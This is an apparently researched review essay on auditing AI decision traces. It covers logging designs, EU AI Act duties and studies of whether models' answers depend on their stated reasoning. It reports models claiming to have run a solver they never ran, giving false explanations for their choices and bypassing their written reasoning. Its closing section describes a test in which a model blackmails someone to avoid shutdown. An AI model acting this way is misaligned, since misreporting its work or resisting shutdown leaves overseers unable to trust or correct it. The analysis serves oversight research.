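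The middle method produced the more worrying result for an audit. Its prompt told each model to reach its label by running the solver on the formulas, but the models often returned a definite label such as "entailment" without running anything. When the researchers ran the code, the result was neutral. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*, because it makes an informal judgement look like a formal proof. They found it in all five models, at rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen if invalid programs are left out.

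A label produced by scope laundering can still be correct. The formulas may lack a premise that the model took from the text, in which case the model could be right and the solver wrong. But the verdict in the trace would not come from the formulas recorded with it, and an auditor could not use those formulas to find the model's assumptions. Scope laundering is easy to prevent if the surrounding software runs the solver and records its output, instead of accepting the model's claim to have run it.

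### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a checker that divides the work this way. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how a company uploads a document, such as a returns policy, and the service turns it into logical rules and a list of variables. When a chatbot answers a customer, several language models translate the exchange into premises and claims, and a solver tests the claims against the rules.

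A claim is "satisfiable" if its truth depends on "additional assumptions not provided in the input context", according to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*. For such a claim, the checker returns two scenarios, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. In the refund case, these might differ only in the delivery date. AWS advises developers to compare the scenarios to find the missing condition, then rewrite the answer, ask the user, or send the answer with a caveat. The checker does not block anything, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, so the developer's application has to act on the result.

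This is a practical way to expose an assumption, but it depends on how the translation sorts the sentences into premises and claims. AWS notes that a chatbot's answer can contain both. Suppose the chatbot writes that the customer returned the goods 32 days after receiving them and so cannot have a refund. If the translation treats the 32 days as a premise, the refusal follows and the result is "valid", even though the figure has no support outside the answer. AWS recommends keeping the rules that support a valid result for audit. A reviewer would also need to know whether each premise came from the customer, the shop's records or the chatbot.

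A valid result also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who says they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the checker may find the claim valid. It should list the fake note among the parts of the input it could not translate, but a developer who reads only the verdict will not see that the note is fake.

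### Who decides which assumptions are allowed

In ARGOS, a language model decides, using a score threshold of 0.3. In ABDA-NL, the user decides. In Amazon's checker, the people who write the policy decide in advance, and a report links each rule to the statements in the source document that support it. A rule without such support is an assumption made by whoever wrote or extracted it.

Wang and colleagues would give the decision to lawyers. When the solver returns "neutral", it would look for the smallest set of additional premises that would make the statement entailed or contradicted, and present it for approval. For the clause about permitted purposes, the lawyer would only have to answer whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. This seems much more manageable than listing all the relevant background knowledge beforehand, but Wang and colleagues have not tested it.

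The smallest set of assumptions may not be the most plausible. As in the umbrella example, a single premise that restates the whole inference is always enough to reach the conclusion, so the system would have to restrict which assumptions it proposes. It should probably also show what would support the opposite answer. A reviewer who sees only "Accept that the goods arrived by 28 February?" may approve it, but would have a reason to call the carrier if the system also showed that any later date means a refund.

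Experts will not always agree on what counts as an assumption. Wang and colleagues' two annotators gave the same label to 81.0% of the pairs, and most of their disagreements were over whether a statement was entailed or neutral. Some of the final labels are also debatable. For example, one passage covers all information "regardless of the way or form" in which a party discloses it, yet the statement "Confidential Information may include verbally conveyed information" is labeled neutral. Many lawyers would say that speech is plainly a way of disclosing information, so the statement follows without a further assumption.

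Reviewers don't need to approve rules like the one that connects Charlie's birth year to his age, and if they have to approve fifty of them, they will probably stop reading. A model could reasonably supply these rules, as long as the trace marks them as the model's own. A missing delivery date is different because somebody can look it up. If nobody can find it, the shop has to choose between using the order date, which favours the shop, and presuming that the return was in time, which favours the customer. A language model can't settle that choice by common sense, so the shop should make it openly, as a rule in its policy.

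## Storing, replaying and reviewing traces

A customer might dispute the refund decision months later. By then the shop may have changed its returns policy, its rule for missing delivery dates and its language model. To reconstruct the decision, a reviewer needs copies of what the system used at the time, because links would lead to the current versions.

| Field | Entry in the refund case | Problem if it is missing |
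|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's request and the order record, in full | Nobody can run the case again |
| Model and prompt versions, with settings | The exact model, the translation prompt and the sampling settings | A reviewer can't tell whether a later change in answers came from the model or the prompt |
| Source content and its hash | The returns policy as it read that day | The reviewer may judge the refusal against a newer policy |
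| Formulas | Refund ↔ *r* − *d* ≤ 30 | The reviewer can't find a mistranslation |
| Assumptions and their origin | A1: *d* = 27 February 2026, system default | The reviewer can't tell whether software or staff supplied the date |
| Solver version, settings and output | "Unsatisfiable", with the core | A timeout can pass for an undetermined result |
| Human edits | Who changed a value, with the old and new values | An employee's correction looks like the system's own output |
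| Time of each step | Retrieval at 10:02, refusal at 10:03 | The reviewer can't tell whether the carrier's email arrived before the refusal |

Extra log entries can't make up for a missing field, as Nian and colleagues proved for policy checks.

Some of these fields are partly outside the shop's control. If it rents its language model, it can log the text it sent and received, but it has to rely on the provider to report which model ran and whether a filter altered the text. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditors lose sight of data when it crosses a technical or organisational boundary. In their example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot that they feel overwhelmed, a company database adds their recent messages about late-night work, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the employee ends up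 with a formal report on file. Each operator's log could be complete and still not explain how the report came about.

### Hashes and append-only logs

A *hash* is a short string of characters that a fixed formula computes from a file. With a standard formula such as SHA-256, changing "30 days" to "14 days" in the returns policy gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write another text with the same hash. A reviewer who has the original hash can therefore check that the stored policy is the text the system used. But nobody can recover the policy from its hash, so the shop must also keep the text.

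In an *append-only* log, software can add entries but not change or delete them. If an employee corrects A1 to 2 March, the log gains an entry with the new date and the old entry stays.

Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, combine the two ideas to protect the documents that AI agents read. For version *n* of a document, their software computes

chain(*n*) = SHA-256(chain(*n* − 1) : content hash(*n*) : *n* : editor : time of edit)

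Each value depends on the one before it, so changing an old version, its editor or its date breaks every later link. Whenever somebody publishes a document, ContextNest also saves a *checkpoint*, which lists the current version and chain hash of every published document. When an agent reads a document, the trace records the document's address, version, author and last edit, the time of the read, and the current checkpoint. A reviewer can then rebuild the whole collection as it stood at that moment. In the shop example, this would show whether the 30-day or the 14-day page was current.

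The chain catches careless or partial tampering, but Sulpovar and colleagues' claim that it also exposes an attacker who can write to the stored histories seems too strong. The formula contains no secret, so the attacker could change an old policy and recompute every later hash, and the chain would still pass verification. ContextNest can rebuild a lost checkpoint log from the document histories, and the attacker could use the same procedure to make the checkpoints match. The usual remedy is to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside the shop, such as the auditor, who can compare it with the chain later. Sulpovar and colleagues have planned a test with six kinds of tampering but have not reported results.

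### Evidence that later changes

A system may also use information that the shop doesn't own, such as the carrier's tracking page. When an agent fetches such data, ContextNest by default records only a hash of it. If the page later disappears, nobody can recover its contents from the hash.

ContextNest therefore has an optional "staged" state, in which it keeps the full result but hides it from other sessions. A person can review the copy and promote it to a permanent document. Sulpovar and colleagues write that an auditor could then see the exact evidence six months later. By default, though, the software deletes the content after 30 days unless somebody has promoted or pinned it, and keeps only its hash so that the chain still verifies. The shop would have to set a retention period longer than the time customers have to dispute a refusal.

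### Writing the record before the action

The order in which the software logs and emails the refusal also matters. If it sends the email and crashes before logging the refusal, the customer has a decision that the shop has no record of. If it logs the refusal first and then crashes, a reviewer can see that the trace has no confirmation of the email and check whether it went out.

*AISAC* (Bhattacharya and Som, 2025) describes a scientific assistant at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that follows this order. Planning agents delegate parts of a task to helper agents, which search documents and run tools. A central software component writes every delegation, tool call and retrieval result to the trace before the next action can start. Each entry identifies the agent, its role, its depth in the chain of delegation, the server that ran the model and the limit on how much text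 the model could receive. The software gives planning agents no way to call tools themselves, so they can't bypass the trace by doing so.

Bhattacharya and Som's guarantee of a complete trace can cover only what passes through their software, AISAC. AISAC can call partner agents on other organisations' machines but has no formal way to verify how those agents behaved. It also lets agents run code after a safety check, but the check can miss commands that the code builds while running, and these might leave no entries of their own in the trace.

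*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a system must write a valid record of the decision before storing a memory, approving a plan or updating an obligation. The records are *typed*, meaning each field accepts only a certain kind of entry. The fields cover the claim, the kind of reasoning it requires, the premises, the missing evidence and the verdict. Software rejects any record that doesn't fit the format, and corrections are added as new revisions.

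In the refund case, the claim would be that the shop owes no refund, the missing evidence would be the delivery date, and the verdict might be "defer". The program that sends refusals would read this record, hold the letter and add its decision to it. Chang and Chang separate the verdict from the decision so that programs can respond differently to the same record. The shop could accept the default date for a cheap item but wait for the carrier's reply about an expensive one.

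Type checking catches an empty field or a malformed date, but it would not catch A1, because 27 February is a valid date even though it is a guess.

### Which designs have results

TRACE is only a proposal. In its main example, a flood rescue, a forecasting model assigns high confidence to a plan although the model's own reliability scores are poor, so the system holds the plan until a drone has checked the route. Chang and Chang call this an illustration and leave the evaluation to future work. Argonne uses AISAC for research on combustion, materials and process safety, but Bhattacharya and Som have not yet published an evaluation.

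Sulpovar and colleagues report small experiments on ContextNest, which the first author's company develops. One experiment used 30 questions about facts that differed between an archived and a current version of a document. Choosing current documents by their tags led to correct answers on 29 questions (97%). With BM25 search, 28 answers (93%) were correct when the index included the archived versions and 27 (90%) when it did not.

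Removing the archived versions made BM25 slightly worse, so stale text can't explain most of the gap, although Sulpovar and colleagues present the result as a clear win for governed documents. They do show one case of stale text causing a wrong answer, when the model confidently described an error format that the organisation had retired. The tags also gave their method an advantage, since those for a question about serious incidents pointed directly to the incident handbook.

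### What a replay can repeat

A reviewer can replay a decision by rerunning every stage, or by using the stored output of some stages and rerunning only the rest. Rerunning every stage works only if each one produces the same output each time.

| Stage | Result when run again on the same input |
|---|---|
| Search by tags or BM25 over a saved index | Same documents |
| Approximate vector search | May change if the shop rebuilds the index |
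| Search of live web pages | Changes as the pages change |
| Translation by a language model | May change |
| Solver | Same verdict with the same version and settings, unless it runs out of time |
| Date arithmetic | Same |

Vector search turns each text into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists, usually with a shortcut that can miss some of them. In a second experiment, Sulpovar and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each on 1,060 artificial documents. Tags and BM25 always returned the same documents, but vector search results varied for 40 of the 50 queries. On average, 61% of the combined results from two vector search runs appeared in both. The researchers had rebuilt the index in a shuffled order every five runs and chosen a fast, imprecise setting, so the result mostly applies to indexes that change. It is still a good reason to store the passages themselves, since an organization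 that updates its documents will eventually rebuild its index.

A language model's output varies between runs because the model usually picks each word at random, in proportion to its probability. Fixing the model version and always taking the most probable word removes most of this variation, although small numerical differences between machines can still change a word. AISAC supports such settings but does not require them. Because a language model decides which tools to call, the calls can vary too, so Bhattacharya and Som's claim that the same documents and configuration will produce the same tool calls can't hold in general.

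A replay can use stored outputs instead of rerunning stages whose results vary. A reviewer can run the solver on the formulas from the refund trace and confirm the refusal without using a language model. They can also change A1 and run the solver again.

However, a stored formula is only one of the translations the model might have written, and a replay that starts from it will reproduce the answer even if the translation was wrong. The replay also can't show whether the model would translate the policy the same way again, which GPT-5 did not always do in Kim and colleagues' tests. To learn how the model would have handled a policy with a 23-day window, the reviewer has to run the original model, which may be impossible once its provider has retired it.

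### Events and stated reasons

A complete log records what each stage received and returned. For example, it can show that the model received the policy text and returned a formula, and that the solver received that formula and returned "unsatisfiable". It doesn't show why the model wrote that formula.

In AISAC, an agent must attach a rationale to every tool call and delegation. Bhattacharya and Som argue that this commits the agent to a reason before it acts, and they call the result a "complete and human-readable record of intent". The log is a reliable record of which reason the agent gave and when. But a language model wrote that reason, and storing it in a tamper-evident log does not make it a more faithful account of why the agent acted. The same applies to the premises in a TRACE record if a language model fills them in.

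The rationale field can still help reviewers find contradictions. If each request had included a rationale, they might have noticed sooner that the fault-diagnosis agent mentioned Montreal but searched Ashburn. The rationale also stays in the conversation, where the model reads it at later steps, so it may influence what the agent does next even if it misdescribes what the agent has just done.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

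The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging in systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to automatically record events throughout their lifetime that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

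These articles cover events and do not require a record of reasons. Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification: the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a log could probably comply without containing any formulas or assumptions.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, if an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A trace with recorded assumptions would make the explanation easier to provide, but the article doesn't require a trace.

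The logging duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now start on these dates:

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
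|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists the rules that classify systems as high-risk among the postponed provisions, but not Article 86. The right to an explanation under Article 86 therefore probably has little effect until those rules apply.

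The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leave the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. But a new provision lets the European Commission limit some duties for AI in certain regulated products if the laws for those products protect people at least as well. The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19, but not those in Article 26.

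Companies also have little official guidance on what to log. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. The shop's refund system would probably fall outside all these rules, since handling returns is not one of the listed uses.

### Whether reviewers find the errors

A trace helps only if somebody can read it and notice what is wrong, and an exact record can be too long for that. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes a musician who wants to make certain songs and lyrics public in cloud storage. The access policy fits on half a page, but an exact formula for the files it exposes is more than 4,000 characters long.

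Their tool, PolicySummarizer, computes the exact formula from the policy, and a language model then shortens it. For the musician, the result is two patterns, one for the songs and one for the lyrics. The tool counts how many file names, up to a maximum length, match both the short and exact versions. If the overlap is below a threshold the user sets, it returns the exact version instead.

Vatsa and colleagues tested the tool with 41 people, a mix of graduate students and current or former software engineers. In the first task, participants had to work out what an overly permissive policy exposed. In the second, they had to list the changes between two versions of a policy. They did each task first with the raw policy files and then with the tool.

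| Question | Correct with raw files | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy exposes | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Name an exposed location outside the expected one | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| List the paths that became accessible | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| List the paths that lost access | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

On the last and hardest question, accuracy rose from 39% to 93%. Practice may explain some of the gain, because everybody saw the raw files first. Vatsa and colleagues estimated the practice effect by assuming it caused all of the improvement on the second question. At that rate, about 28 or 29 people would have answered the hardest question correctly on a second attempt without the tool. The estimate is rough, but practice probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

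It is less clear that the participants got better at finding errors. The two versions in the second task looked different but granted the same access, so the correct answer to both questions was "none". With the raw files, people reported changes that had not happened, whereas the tool showed them the answer on the screen. That is valuable, but there was no fault to detect, so Vatsa and colleagues overstate the gain on this question by calling it better "fault detection".

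The study also did not test what happens when the summary is wrong. Participants' average confidence in the second task rose from 2.81 to 4.00 out of 5, which is reasonable only if the tool is right. In a separate test on 546 policies for Amazon's cloud, the language model's short version matched the exact one in 497 cases but had almost nothing in common with it in 27. The threshold is meant to stop such summaries, and Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring a perfect match for high-stakes reviews. A summary without that check could make a reviewer more confident in a mistake, and so could a tidy list of citations or reasoning steps.

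A language model's own explanation is a poor substitute for the exact computation. Vatsa and colleagues also asked several models to predict whether policies would allow or deny particular requests, half of which should have been allowed. The best model, Grok 3, was right 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet its descriptions of policies were very consistent. When it rebuilt a policy from its own description and described the result, the two descriptions scored 96% for similarity. Newer models may well predict better, but consistent descriptions would not show that they do.

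The participants in this study read policies and summaries, not decision traces. A more direct test would give one group of reviewers refund traces with planted mistakes, such as a default delivery date or a reversed rule, and another group the one-pass answers with the same source documents. Researchers should count both the mistakes reviewers catch and the correct decisions they reject, since suspicious reviewers would catch more mistakes simply by rejecting more decisions.

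PolicySummarizer suggests a way to present a trace. A reviewer reading the six steps of the refund derivation would find every inference valid and might overlook A1. A solver could compute the condition the refusal depends on (arrival by 28 February), and the shop could put it at the top of the record.

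## Testing whether the answer depends on the recorded steps

A reviewer who sees that the refusal depends on arrival by 28 February might change A1 to 2 March and expect the shop to pay. If a solver derives the decision and a template writes the letter, the decision will change, because the trace is faithful by construction. But many systems give both the question and the record to a language model, which writes the final answer. There are then two routes to the answer:

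- question → record → answer
- question → answer

A model that takes the second route answers without using the record. In the refund case, it could read the order and return dates in the customer's message, count 32 days and refuse the refund. The recorded derivation also ends in a refusal, so a reviewer comparing the two finds nothing wrong. To tell the routes apart, an auditor has to change the record while keeping the question fixed. Khan and Bhuyan's planting probe does something similar for citations.

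Nwadike and colleagues trace the concern to two studies from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that features of a prompt could sway a model without appearing in its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that a model's answer could stay the same when they cut its reasoning short or inserted mistakes.

Papers in this area define "faithful" differently. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, labels a chain of reasoning faithful if its answer is right and its steps contain no verifiable defect, which is a test of correctness.

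### Breaking the Chain

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, on four tasks in which a fixed function computes the answer from the record, so every edit to the record implies exactly one new answer. This avoids a problem with free-form reasoning, where it is often unclear what answer an edit should lead to.

| Task | Record the model fills in | Edit | Cases |
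|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True or false for each rubric item | Flip an item | 1,233 |
| Checking factual claims | Yes or no to each sub-question | Flip an answer | 178 |
| Checking claims about a table | A query over the table | Change a column or operator | 1,252 |
| Predicting what code returns | The value of each variable at each step | Change a value | 788 |

The model first writes a record and an answer. If the record is right, the researchers introduce an error that implies a different answer (a *counterfactual* edit). If the record is wrong, they replace it with the right one (a *correction*). They then ask the question again with the new record already written at the start of the model's reply, and the model adds only the answer.

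In one case, Qwen3 8B graded a student's explanation of why removing each successive electron from silicon takes more energy. It marked seven of the eight rubric items true and gave 7 points. When the researchers changed one of those items to false, the model gave 6. For another student, they replaced the model's faulty checklist with the correct one, which had two true items, and the grade fell from 6 to 2. Somov and colleagues write that the faulty checklist supported a grade of 6, but it had only four true items, so the grade did not match the checklist even before the edit.

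Let *m* be the record the model wrote, *y* its answer, and *f* the fixed function. Let *m*\* be the edited record and *y*\* the answer the model gives after the edit. The two scores are:

*F*(ID) = share of cases in which *f*(*m*) = *y*

*F*(Strong) = share of cases in which *f*(*m*) = *y* and *f*(*m*\*) = *y*\*

The first score is how often the answer agrees with the model's own record. The second also requires the answer after the edit to agree with the edited record. The table gives both scores as percentages averaged over all 12 models, and lists agreement after the edit separately.

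| Task | Agrees before the edit, *F*(ID) | Agrees after the edit | Agrees both times, *F*(Strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63.3 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| Factual claims | 69.8 | 54.6 | 45.6 |
| Table claims | 29.2 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Code output | 46.3 | 30.3 | 22.8 |

The two scores differ by 18 to 24 points on three of the tasks (Somov and colleagues report about 18 to 23) and by 7 points on table claims. Somov and colleagues conclude that models use the record as context that influences the answer, but do not reliably base the answer on it.

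### Miscalculation or bypass

The gap alone is weak evidence that models bypass the record. Suppose a model always uses the checklist but adds it up correctly only 80% of the time. Its answers would agree with the record 80% of the time before the edit and, if its mistakes are independent, 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) both before and after it. That is a 16-point gap without any bypassing. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, shows this pattern in chemistry grading. Its answers agreed with the record 83% of the time before the edit, 83% after it and 70% both times, close to the 69% expected if its mistakes were independent (0.83 × 0.83).

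The model's results on code are different. Its answers agreed with its own traces 74% of the time but with the edited traces only 17% of the time, and it passed both checks in 16% of cases. Poor calculation probably doesn't explain this, since the same model predicted the right output for 71% of the programs.

Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models skip the trace and work out the answer from the code. They give the example of a function that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace records 4 as the intermediate value, and the function returns 8. If the researchers change the 4 to 7, a model that uses the trace should answer 14, but one that reads the code will still answer 8.

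The models also followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, which could be a problem for systems that rely on reviewers to fix mistakes. However, corrections apply only to cases where the model got the record wrong. These cases are probably harder, which may explain part of the difference.

### Handing the last step to a tool

In a second experiment by Somov and colleagues, the models only had to copy the checklist, query or trace into a call to a tool, which then computed the answer. The gap between the scores fell below 3 points for most combinations of model and task. The main exceptions were two small models that had trouble writing a proper tool call in chemistry grading. Gemma-2 2B had a gap of 26 points there, and Falcon-3 3B had a gap of 18. The size of the improvement on factual claims is uncertain, because the paper gives the starting gap for Qwen3 8B as 63 points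 in this part and 41 in the main results.

Somov and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that most of the original gap came from the difficulty of the calculation, but on code they take the same kind of improvement as evidence that the model bypassed the recorded steps. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the tool removes both the calculation and the chance to answer directly from the question without using the record. The distinction hardly matters to a system designer, since the tool fixes both problems. Software could also copy the record into the tool, which would remove the remaining errors.

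The tool makes the answer depend on a record that may be wrong. Average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on table claims, from 59% to 50% on factual claims and from 40% to 30% on code, but barely changed in chemistry grading. Accuracy probably fell because the models had been reaching some right answers by ignoring their own faulty records.

### Stronger prompts and preference training

The standard prompt did not mention that anyone might edit the record, so a model could reasonably have treated a conflict between the record and the question as a mistake. Somov and colleagues tried two stronger prompts. One stated that the record might have changed and took priority over the question. The other told the model to treat the record as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even against common sense.

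The reported gains are limited and inconsistent, and the evidence comes mainly from two models with 8 billion parameters. With the strongest prompt, Qwen3 8B's *F*(Strong) score rose from 52% to 63% in chemistry grading, fell from 31% to 21% on factual claims, and stayed at 30% on code.

The full results are more encouraging for some larger models. On factual claims, the strongest prompt raised Qwen3 32B from 50% to 76% and Llama 3.1 70B from 59% to 75%. Qwen3-235B fell from 10% to 1% on the same task, but its accuracy also fell from 40% to zero, so it may have stopped producing answers in the required format.

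The researchers also trained the two 8-billion-parameter models with direct preference optimization, a method that uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. The preferred response followed the edited record, and the other kept the original answer. *F*(Strong) changed as follows, in percent:

| Task | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 52 → 73 | 27 → 29 |
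| Factual claims | 31 → 29 | 26 → 29 |
| Table claims | 19 → 26 | 17 → 18 |
| Code output | 30 → 37 | 22 → 34 |

Most of the gains are small, although the abstract describes a substantial improvement, and Llama's result on code varied widely between training runs. Qwen's result on factual claims is the most useful for an auditor. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, and its agreement with its own checklists rose from 72% to 93%. But it was no more likely to pass both checks, so the gap grew from 41 to 64 points. Someone who looked only at accuracy and agreement would have concluded that the checklist now controlled the answer.

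### Models that reason before answering

Somov and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning of the Qwen3 models so that all the models ran under similar conditions. Their results may not apply to models that can reason about an edited record before answering.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested 12 open models with reasoning switched on. They inserted a flawed argument at the start of each model's reasoning, let the model continue, and classified 49.7% of the outputs as unfaithful. For an output to count as faithful, the reasoning and answer had to agree, both with and without the inserted argument, unless the model explained the change in position. The inserted argument also had to change the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

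Most failures were of the first kind, where the reasoning supported one answer and the model gave another without explanation. They were most common in mathematics and code, where a model can often solve the problem independently. The 49.7% is hard to interpret as a measure of bad behaviour, though. Under Han and colleagues' definition, a model that spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer also seems to fail, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed.

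### Changing the model's internal state

Editing the text changes what the model can read, whereas *activation patching* leaves the text alone and copies internal activations between runs. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared the two methods. Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to study citations.

The task was to follow a chain of two to six invented facts. Suppose the prompt states that the owner of A is B, the neighbour of B is C, and the neighbour of D is E, then asks for the neighbour of A's owner. The model writes "Step 1: B", then "Step 2: C", and answers C. The researchers make a second version in which the owner of A is D. They record the activations where the model writes "D" in the second run and copy them into the first run where it writes "B". If the model uses its stated step, it should now answer E. Checking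 for E is stricter than checking whether the answer changes at all, because copying activations could change the answer just by disrupting the model.

When the researchers patched layer 4 of Qwen3-4B, the answer changed to the predicted one in 78.3% of cases, compared with 76.9% at layer 8. They use layer 8 as their main result because patching an early layer is nearly the same as swapping the word. Copying the same activations to an unrelated position at layer 8 produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time. By layer 20 of 36, patching had no effect, presumably because the model had already processed the step.

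Replacing the word in the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared the two tests case by case and found 111 cases where only text editing succeeded and 14 where only patching did. They conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness by 11.4 points.

Patching may also understate how much the answer depends on the recorded step. The patch changes one layer at a time, so the layers below it still contain the original word. Even when the researchers patched the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases. I would be wary of reading much into a difference of this size between two imperfect tests.

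Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its stated steps than the larger Qwen3-4B. Patching at its best middle layer produced the predicted answer 54.8% of the time overall. The rate fell from 68.4% for chains of two facts to 29.7% for chains of six, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every length.

Both figures come only from runs in which the model had originally answered correctly and in the right format, which was 224 of 250 problems for the larger model and 120 for the smaller one. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how such a filter can inflate a score. Let *A* be 1 if the model responds correctly to an edit and 0 otherwise, and let *C* be 1 if its original answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Keeping only the correct answers changes the measured rate by

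Cov(*A*, *C*) / *P*(*C* = 1)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to occur together. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, GLM-5.3 responded correctly to 50.7% of all edits, but to 58.1% of those on problems it had originally got right. Pan and Pan presented each edited problem as a new task, so their score is close to ordinary accuracy, but the formula applies to any test with this filter. The filter removed more than half of the smaller Qwen model's runs, so its 54.8% may be particularly flattering.

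### Inserted reasoning

The text of a model's reasoning can also strongly affect its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, gave three reasoning models requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". Nearly every list included Einstein. They then inserted text into the model's private reasoning that gave a reason to leave him out. One extreme reason was hatred of humans, and a plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Afterwards, they asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein.

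The table covers 50 such requests and 45,000 generated lists, with all figures in percent.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected item listed, nothing inserted | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Expected item listed, extreme reason inserted | 26.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Expected item listed, plausible reason inserted | 43.6 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Model acknowledged the extreme reason | 5.1 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
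| Model acknowledged the plausible reason | 35.3 | 70.9 | 14.2 |

The models usually followed the inserted reason but then gave a different one, such as a preference for a wider range of scientific fields. An auditor who asks a model to explain its decision could therefore get a false explanation even when the real cause is in the trace.

The paper's title is too sweeping, since Qwen3-235B acknowledged plausible reasons most of the time. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 may also be too low. Hao and colleagues write in one place that they asked the follow-up question about all 30,000 lists made with an inserted reason, but some of those lists still included the expected item, so there was no omission to explain.

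Inserted reasoning can affect physical actions too. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports tests of a robot controller that writes out its reasoning before it moves. When the researchers gave it a corrupted instruction, replacing its reasoning with a correct version recovered 47.8 percentage points of lost success. Corrupting the reasoning under a correct instruction lowered success by 20.8 points. An attacker with the access needed to correct the robot's reasoning can therefore also mislead the robot.

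### Why the results differ

In one study, Qwen3-235B followed edited code traces 17% of the time. In another, it left out an expected item more than 90% of the time after a reason to do so was inserted. The model's built-in reasoning was off in the first study and probably on in the second, but the tasks also differed greatly. A program has one right output, which the model can work out without the trace. Who belongs on a list of great scientists is a matter of judgment, and the inserted text told the model what to do.

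The chain of invented facts falls between these cases. The model could start again from the question, but continuing from the last name it wrote is easier. Because the words are invented, the model can't have learned the answer in training. The model also writes out the remaining steps after the edit, whereas the models in *Breaking the Chain* had to give the final answer immediately.

The effect of a flawed step can depend on difficulty, even within a single task. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, inserted flawed steps while Qwen3-4B judged whether requests for music playlists were safe. In cases they call easy, the model's internal representation of safety changed briefly and recovered. In hard cases, which they defined as those where inserted errors made the model perform worse, the change lasted for several steps. Given that definition,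 a lasting change is not very surprising, but it does suggest that the flawed step affected the model's internal assessment and was not just copied into the answer.

An edit can also leave the answer unchanged because the rest of the record still supports it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changes to a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to repetition in the reasoning. If an auditor changes A1 to 2 March but leaves "32 days" in the next line, a model that uses the record could still refuse the refund. *Project Ariadne* (2026) avoids this by rerunning an agent from the edited step, so that it regenerates the later steps. In the refund case, the solver would recount from 2 March and replace "32 days" with "29 days" before the language model received the record.

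### Whether an edited record is a fair test

A model may ignore an edit because the new text is unlike anything it would have written. The test would then understate how much the model normally relies on its record.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the model's reasoning. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other reasoning had little effect on the blackmail rate. They also let the model continue from the same point many times and chose continuations that expressed the same idea. These had much larger effects, and for some ideas the blackmail stopped entirely.

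Repeated sampling also helps when a model restates an idea that researchers have removed. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that set out a plan affected it more. A reviewer reading the original reasoning could easily have thought self-preservation was the motive.

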